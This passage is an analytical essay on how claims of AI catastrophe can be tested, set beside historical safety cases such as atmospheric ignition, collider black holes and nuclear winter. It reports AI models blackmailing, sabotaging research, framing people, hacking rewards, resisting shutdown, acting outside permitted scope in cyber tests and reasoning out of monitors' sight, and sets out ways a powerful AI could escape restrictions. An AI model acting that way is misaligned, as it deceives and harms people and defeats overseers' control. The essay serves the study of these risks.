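If they double every four months, it should have reached about 7.7 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was consistent with both trends. After a full year the two trends would predict about 16 and 40 hours, which would be easier to tell apart. But METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

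Even a straight line that fits the data well can mislead if equal steps on the scale don't represent equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

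The trend may also continue without showing how capable models are at other kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. He found that, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap was growing. Anyone who uses the chart to predict superintelligence therefore has to explain why progress on the test tasks will carry over to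 messier work.

Researchers can extrapolate misbehaviour in the same way. Suppose a company's last four models faked results in 16%, 8%, 4% and 2% of unfamiliar tasks. The trend predicts 1% for the next model, or about 10 faked results in 1,000 tasks. If the model fakes 60, the trend has failed and can no longer support an argument that the model is safe. If it fakes about 10, we have reason to trust the trend for one more generation, but much less reason to trust it for ten.

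No trend can rule out a sudden change just beyond the last measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. But people can count how often forecasts that extend a trend have missed such changes. If two of the last ten failed badly, 99% confidence in the next one would be unjustified.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

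When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. This had been enough for chatbots, but people were starting to use models as agents, and Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed people in tests where it acted on its own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the lack of safety training for agents was largely to blame. Pessimists can say that a method stopped working when models gained new abilities, while optimists can say that Anthropic noticed the problem and worked on it. Anthropic could do so because the models had no power to stop it.

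Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to fix the problem in older models. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time when placed in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to give people thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas improved its own behaviour even more. The rate fell to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much data as they needed to reach that rate with examples like the test, and the model also behaved better in a broader set of checks.

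Training a model on situations like those in a test can also make the test's results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Someone who saw only the blackmail result would have thought Sonnet 4.5 was safer than it was. Cotra has a similar worry about the scores companies publish, since outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.

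What a model learns from good examples also depends on what it has read before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about how they should behave, then trained both identically in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the same training can produce different motives. But Li and colleagues chose the documents to influence those values, so the result also suggests that developers can have some control over a model's motives.

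To find out whether a fix also works on more capable models, researchers can develop it on a small model and try it on a bigger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this with AI agents, which invented fixes for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and the agents could train the small model in about half an hour on a single chip. The fixes also haven't been tried on a model capable of taking over the world, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

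*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, is less encouraging. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over and others don't. But before people rely on a method for a system that can't safely be tested, they need to know whether it will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues said they were surprised by how well some of their methods worked, so they could not have reliably predicted this. A good next step would be for researchers to record which new methods they expect to carry over, then check how often they are right.

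### Models that are safe because they are weak

A model is dangerous only if it both could and would do great harm. A company can therefore argue that its model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe or because it would not. Only the second argument might still hold as models improve.

Anthropic said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Three METR researchers examined this claim in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect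 a higher risk if there were one.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, and a 0.1% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The risk is

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005%.

If its successor is just as likely to try but has a 20% chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 1%, two hundred times higher. (These numbers are also invented.) The company's safety argument is then weaker, even though its alignment training is no worse.

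The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto what they published, though they say they did not change any conclusions. Unpublished examples in the internal report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic also argued from its experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in the new ones. This extrapolation is only as good as Anthropic's ability to find such misalignment in the earlier models.

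The argument from weakness already seems to be losing force. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible", whereas the 2026 rating was higher, at "low". Anthropic has also set a warning threshold for when AI begins to automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

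### When measurement falls behind

A method of measurement may also stop working because AI has improved, as happened with METR's study of programmers. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to save them time, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR (2026) explains that these choices removed from the experiment the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which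 probably made the problem worse.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and another that takes 4 hours with or without AI. AI reduces her total from 24 hours to 6, a saving of 75%. If she submits only the second task, the study will measure no time saved.

The raw results looked better for AI than those of the first study. Developers who returned from that study took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026 METR said that AI probably sped developers up, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and studies of what developers do in their normal work.

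METR's first result, that AI slowed programmers down, was a fair description of the tools of early 2025. People who cited it a year later were describing tools that many programmers no longer used, but no equally good experiment had replaced it. Safety research could fall behind in the same way. Much of what researchers know about models' motives comes from reading their written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, researchers will know least about the motives of the most important models, so they have reason to develop other methods while they can still check the results against what models write.

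### How old predictions turned out

Some predictions about advanced AI are now old enough to check. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He wrote that without special precautions it would "resist being turned off" and try to break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources.

Models have since resisted shutdown in experiments and broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Few people in 2008 would have expected this of software that was only supposed to complete a task, so Omohundro deserves credit. But he expected such drives in sufficiently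 advanced AI "of any design", and chess programs far better than any human have never resisted being switched off. He could reply that these programs have no information about the world outside the board. He also said that the drives would appear unless people explicitly counteracted them, which makes the prediction hard to refute, because if a model accepts shutdown, someone can always say that its training counteracted the drive.

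In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom similarly claimed that certain instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, were "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scoring are a good small-scale example of this. But Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves better and better as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. So far, we have seen models with no chance of taking over misbehave openly and often clumsily, which a patient schemer would not do.

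*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others wrote in 2016, has one of the best records of prediction. It warned about reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might switch off its own camera. The paper said reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". AI agents now regularly hack their rewards. Cotra writes that there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting round safeguards to complete a task. It is less clear whether they do it in a growing share of tasks. Barnett and colleagues also accept that reward hacking is a real risk, so the prediction's success doesn't help settle which side is right about catastrophe.

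These writers largely failed to foresee language models. They mostly imagined an AI that pursued a goal from the start and had to discover human wishes, whereas today's systems learn from a huge amount of human writing before anyone trains them to do a job. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither this nor how easy it would be to make AI with today's abilities friendly. Bostrom thought an AI with an adult's command of language would be able to do everything else people can, or come very close. Chatbots could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject by 2023, but three years later they still had trouble with tasks that need good judgement.

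Cotra notes that people also used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them work without a person approving each step. Developers have now done all three. This counts against anyone who expected caution to prevent danger, and even some pessimists had assumed developers would at least try to keep a powerful AI isolated. But Cotra adds that superintelligence has not arrived out of nowhere, though much of the speculation ten or fifteen years ago suggested it might.

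Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano made more precise predictions. They disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly, as Christiano thought, or in sudden jumps. In 2021 and 2022 they discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

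The likelihood ratio is at least 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, so Yudkowsky's view gained some support, but only a little, because both men had thought a gold unlikely. Without a gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests, and the models failed to solve it in 2025.

Sceptics have also made predictions that we can check. In November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years of research had not produced "sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or intractable lethal misalignment", all of which the argument for catastrophe requires. A year later, his claim seems to hold up to a different degree for each of the three.

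AI is now speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that it might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up is a step towards the autonomous self-improvement that El Louadi had in mind, although people still direct the research.

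He did not define strategic awareness. AI agents showed it in 2026 if it means understanding what access to other people's computers would let them do and making plans to get it. It could also mean having a long-term plan for gaining power, but nobody has found that in an AI system or observed intractable lethal misalignment. El Louadi argues that sixty years without these phenomena should make us more sceptical, but for most of that time both sides would have expected to see none of them.

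Two of his charts are also weaker evidence than they seem. One shows steady progress, with no sign that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a law that assumes smooth progress, so it would look smooth whatever happened. The other shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as the models approached that limit.

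### Changing a theory fairly

Almost everyone in this debate has had to change something. There is nothing wrong with that, but we should be suspicious if a theory changes only to escape a bad result. Three questions help to tell the difference:

1. Had anyone published the new version, or something that implies it, before the result?
2. Does the person who changes the theory become less confident of anything?
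3. Does the new version rule out something that we could observe, as Lakatos would ask?

Some pessimists say that language models' grasp of human wishes is no comfort, because the danger was always that an AI would understand what we want and pursue something else. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI might know its programmers meant something different and still follow the goal they had given it. The reply therefore passes the first test, since it predates the models' success at understanding us, though critics suspect pessimists made it up afterward. It does less well on the second if the person making it also once thought that teaching an AI what people value would be very hard, and is no less worried now that this looks easier.

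El Louadi can fairly say that faster research at Anthropic does not refute him, because he specified in advance that the improvement must be sustained and autonomous. He would have more trouble arguing that the agents of 2026 lack strategic awareness, because he would need to explain what an agent that had it would do.

Christiano dealt with this problem in 2022 by writing that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden take-off in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%. When the models later won, anyone could look up how much he had said he might change his estimate.

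## Testing a claim of disaster without causing the disaster

If someone claims that an experiment would kill everyone, nobody should check the claim by running the experiment. Scientists who faced this problem before found several substitutes. Some calculated what would happen, and others looked for places where the same conditions had already occurred naturally. Biologists built what they feared inside a sealed laboratory, and climate scientists studied smaller disasters of the same kind. Weinberg might have called some of these questions trans-scientific, but the substitutes answered a good part of them.

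### Calculating whether the air could burn

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, and they agreed that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But when the first bomb went off in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

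Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument for safety in a secret report the following year. The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The three physicists didn't know the fusion rate, so they deliberately overestimated it, for example by assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse.

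Even on these assumptions, the air always lost energy faster than fusion could replace it. The margin was smallest at roughly a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Bethe (1946) told the public that the air around a bomb would reach only about one million degrees, far below that temperature.

Bethe also looked for evidence in nature. The centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees, and stars contain plenty of the elements found in air and water. If these elements reacted violently at any temperature up to that, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of the temperature inside a star also came from theory.

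In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing fusion rates. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. When a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, its director, Batzel (1975), reported that his staff had assumed a 375-megaton bomb, more than seven times the largest ever exploded, and air far more reactive than measurements allowed. In the calculation, the reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, and he called a burning atmosphere "completely impossible". *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, a later paper from the same laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could ignite under any circumstances.

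The question is therefore settled, though physicists did not have the measurements until years after the first test. They did not need to follow every nucleus, because a fire that loses energy faster than it gains it must go out.

People who retell the story often attach a probability to it. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of an interview with Compton, in which he seemed to say that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above a certain figure. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the figure as three in a million, and Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which calls the story apocryphal, gives three in 100,000, ninety times Scientific American's figure. It calls the probability that people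 will lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant". Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the air. The physicists based their case for safety on the energy balance, and none of these figures strengthened it.

Nuclear physicists got another important calculation wrong. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?*, a talk about superintelligence, with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. They had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, and it supplied much of the extra energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) points out that on the day of the test, a journal published an estimate, about seven times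 too low, of how readily lithium-7 produces bomb fuel by one route. Batzel's calculation left room for errors of that size, because his staff had deliberately set many of the reaction rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

### Asking whether nature has already run the experiment

The Large Hadron Collider, which started up at the CERN laboratory near Geneva in 2008, smashes protons together at very high energies. Some people feared that it would make a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at much higher energies than any collider can reach. Since the Moon has survived them, such collisions appear to be safe.

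The argument has a gap, because collisions in a collider differ from those in nature. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, anything the collision produces keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this by adding evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. Their argument has three layers, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain:

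1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once.
2. If they don't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays can have left the Earth unharmed only if black holes quickly lose their electric charge. Otherwise they would have stopped inside it. Known physics suggests that black holes that can't evaporate can't lose their charge either.
3. If both of these arguments are wrong, there are two possibilities. The black holes may grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. If they grow faster, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

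This was not CERN's original argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), by a law professor, traces how it changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the new collider might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN then relied on the argument that black holes would evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory cast doubt on it in 2004. Johnson thinks this history could be a sign that physicists were defending a conclusion they had already reached. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in CERN's own theory division. John Ellis, who worked on one of the safety reports, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion".

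Johnson is right that the reviewers had an interest in the answer, and that it would have been hard to find particle physicists who did not. But the 2008 argument was much better than the 1999 one because it depended on something outsiders could check. Any astronomer, including one who wants to prove CERN wrong, can look for old white dwarfs. Their existence rules out a fast-growing black hole, as long as physicists have correctly worked out what one would do to a star.

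### When the safety argument may be wrong

That condition is the subject of Ord and colleagues' paper. Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. This is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and reports contain mistakes. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

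Here P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Say that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. They also discuss a safety case for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York. The safety case used about 30 steps of reasoning to conclude that the risk of the collider producing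 a dangerous form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found what they considered a gap in the safety case for that collider. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival, but anyone who looks at the evidence must live on a planet that has survived. Thomas argues that this effect does not bias risk estimates. Tegmark and Bostrom replaced the argument with one based on the age at which planets form, and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. The gap had not hidden any danger, but the collider had run for five years before anyone knew that.

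The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand for illustration. Someone who thinks colliders would very probably be harmless even without the safety case could choose one in a billion, which would shrink the second term to one in a trillion and make it negligible. The formula gives no way to choose between these estimates, but it shows that the result depends on P(X|not A). Safety reports usually leave this number out, and until someone has defended a value for it, a report's own tiny probability is of little use.

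A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. This is why three layers of evidence about black holes are better than one very precise calculation.

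Pessimists should use the formula too. Suppose an argument gives a 99.9% probability of an AI catastrophe, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 50% if it were. The total is

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 95%.

The chance of survival has risen from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. An argument can't justify more confidence in its conclusion than we have in the argument, unless we have some other reason to believe the conclusion.

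### Building the feared thing in a sealed laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading biologists called for a pause in the riskiest work. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They had very little evidence about which experiments were more dangerous, but they agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier.

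Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of the US National Institutes of Health, tried something close to the worst case. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters, but is not known to harm people. They put all its genes into a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment building at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a former centre for biological weapons research. A local resident went to court to stop the experiment, but the judge let it go ahead.

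The results came out in 1979. None of the mice became infected after swallowing the living bacteria or being injected with them. A very small dose of polyoma virus itself infects a mouse, and the researchers had a reliable blood test for infection. They would almost certainly have detected infections if the bacteria had been an efficient way to spread the virus, so this was a severe test in Mayo's sense.

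DNA extracted from the bacteria did infect mice when the researchers injected it, if it contained two copies of the virus's genes joined end to end, but it did so much less readily than the virus itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that the experiments had not covered all the risks. They had a point, since a test of one virus in one weakened strain can't show that every combination of genes is safe. But Berg's colleagues had worried most that putting a tumour virus into gut bacteria would make it easier to catch, and the experiment showed that it made polyoma much harder to catch.

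The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules over the next few years, partly because of other evidence, including tests in which volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain and it soon disappeared from their guts. Decades of genetic engineering have since given biologists much broader evidence than the mouse experiments could.

### Studying a smaller disaster

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Burning cities would send up huge amounts of smoke. Sunlight would heat the black soot in the smoke, and the warm smoke would rise above the rain clouds, where it could block the sun for months or years. In the worst cases, temperatures inland would fall by tens of degrees and crops would fail.

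A smaller version of the disaster seemed to arrive in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. In January, before most of the fires were lit, Sagan debated the atmospheric physicist Fred Singer on American television. Sagan said the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the fires to the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a year without a summer. Singer expected the smoke to rise only about a kilometre and come down with the rain within days. That spring, scientists at Britain's Meteorological Office calculated that the Gulf would cool sharply under the smoke but that the world's climate would hardly change.

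The Meteorological Office was about right. Under the densest smoke it was dark at noon, and Sagan later wrote that temperatures over the Gulf fell by 4 to 6 degrees Celsius. But the Asian harvest was spared, and he listed the prediction among his mistakes. Singer was wrong about how high the smoke would rise, since some of it reached several kilometres, but right that it would not last. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who studied the smoke from aircraft, found that the fires had produced fewer particles than expected, and that the smoke was not as black, did not rise very high and did not stay up for long.

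The oil well fires counted against Sagan's judgement, and against any version of nuclear winter theory in which all black smoke rises to great heights. Many people went further and concluded that nuclear winter was a myth. But the fires barely tested what would happen to smoke that rose too high for rain to reach. The theory was about whole cities burning at once, and the wells were hundreds of separate fires spread over a wide area, each too small to drive its smoke that high.

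Wildfires later provided that test. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia created thunderstorms that carried smoke up to about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu and colleagues, who included Toon, reported in 2019 that sunlight then lifted the smoke to 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites could still detect it after eight. They estimated that there were 300,000 tonnes of smoke, of which about 2%, or 6,000 tonnes, was soot. The Kuwait fires gave off more soot than that every two days, at about 3,400 tonnes a day, but had no comparable effect, because the height of the smoke mattered far more than the amount.

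The wildfires confirmed that sunlight can lift sooty smoke and keep it up for months, though the smoke disappeared about 40% sooner than a standard model predicted. But they could not show how much soot a burning city would send up, because cities contain different fuel and may burn differently. Some studies of a war between India and Pakistan assume 5 million tonnes, more than 800 times as much as in 2017, while a team at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that far less would get high enough to matter.

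### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model of the danger would have to contain if we wanted to test it by calculation instead of with a real AI. They start from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a school that pays teachers for exam results may get better results and worse education. Their extreme version, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, is that almost any goal we could write down would lead to human extinction if something pursued it far enough. They take no view on whether it is true.

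The law is weaker than it sounds, since it concerns only unlimited pursuit of a goal. It could be true even if no real AI ever became powerful enough for it to matter. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Whatever goal we specify will be imperfect, because it is very hard to define ideas like "happy" or "alive" exactly.
2. An AI with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
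3. Enough disruption would kill us, because we depend on our bodies and our environment. We would also object, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of us first.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful AI. It could work through people, build copies or tools, disable the restrictions, or do something that nobody had thought of.

They illustrate the last premise with a powerful robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could bribe someone outside, build a second robot without those orders, rub out the chalk, or control people in a way its makers never imagined.

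Kovarik and colleagues use a story about a rocket to show what a model of this argument needs. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. They want to settle the matter with a model, but they may live in a world where nobody has invented calculus. A simple, inaccurate model might still help them. But if the Moon stands still in the model, they can't use it to check whether Bob is right, because it leaves out the motion he is worried about. A model with a moving Moon is better, though it might still mislead them if it leaves out the Moon's width.

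They apply the same reasoning to each premise about AI:

| Premise | What a model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are imperfect | Human concerns that are not basic parts of the model | One in which the AI has buttons marked "help" and "harm" |
| The AI disrupts its surroundings | A world that the AI can take apart | A virtual meeting room full of objects that nobody can change |
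| Disruption kills us | An outcome that stands for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
| Restrictions fail | At least one way round them, such as people to influence or the ability to make copies | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

The model's designer must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. If we want a proof, experts must also be able to find the AI's best strategy in the model and show that it is the best. The real world fails only this last condition. Simple games that mathematicians can solve completely meet it, but tend to fail the others.

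Each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to analyse. The alternative is to experiment, which may require building more and more powerful AI and so increase the risk. Kovarik and colleagues therefore fear that, whether or not the risk is real, the process by which AI could cause our extinction may be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

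They present this as a possibility, and their conditions don't prove more than that. The conditions rule out many simple models, but they can't show that every model that passes is too hard to use. Requiring the AI's best strategy may also be stricter than necessary. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller showed that even an exaggerated fireball would lose energy too fast to spread, without working out exactly what a real one would do. A similar upper limit on what an AI could achieve would be enough to prove safety, if anyone could find one.

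Kovarik and colleagues also concede that the question may split into parts that people can study separately with simpler models. In the rocket story, one person could measure how fast the Moon moves while another timed the rocket. For AI, researchers can test the fourth premise by putting a model behind a restriction and seeing whether it gets out, without representing human extinction. The third premise hardly needs a test, since nobody doubts that people need food and air. But the parts may depend on one another. An AI whose goals are nearly right might leave a weak restriction alone, so results from testing restrictions on one model may not hold for a model with different goals.

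### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, is the best-known formal result about one of these parts, the second premise. It shows that in many simple worlds, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and choose one of nine other outcomes. Each of the ten outcomes gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent always picks the one with the highest score. Each outcome is equally likely to score highest, so the agent will choose to stay on with probability 9/10, even though it has no fear of being switched off.

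Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where *s* is the position, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and V(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, says how much it cares about the future. The factor at the front turns the total into a reward per step. If the agent in our example cares almost equally about all future steps, its power is 0.5 once it is off, the average of a single random score. If it stays on, its power is 0.9, the average of the highest of nine.

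The theorems hold even if the scores aren't random in this way. Any set of scores can be assigned to the endings in different ways. If the choices open to an agent that stays on include a copy of those open to an agent that is off, plus some others, staying on will be best under most of the possible assignments.

The theorem has been proven, so the dispute is about whether its assumptions fit AI. It assumes that the agent knows exactly how its world works, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the last assumption in 2022 and got similar results for many agents that are not perfect planners. But their results still depend on counting possible goals, or possible settings of the agent, and developers don't choose a goal at random. If training reliably produces a goal from the tenth of cases in which the agent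 doesn't resist being switched off, the other nine tenths are irrelevant.

The count also depends on how someone describes the world. If we describe being off in nine ways, according to who pressed the switch and what happened next, and score each one separately, there are nine endings on each side, and staying on will be the agent's best option only half the time. The mathematics doesn't determine which description is correct.

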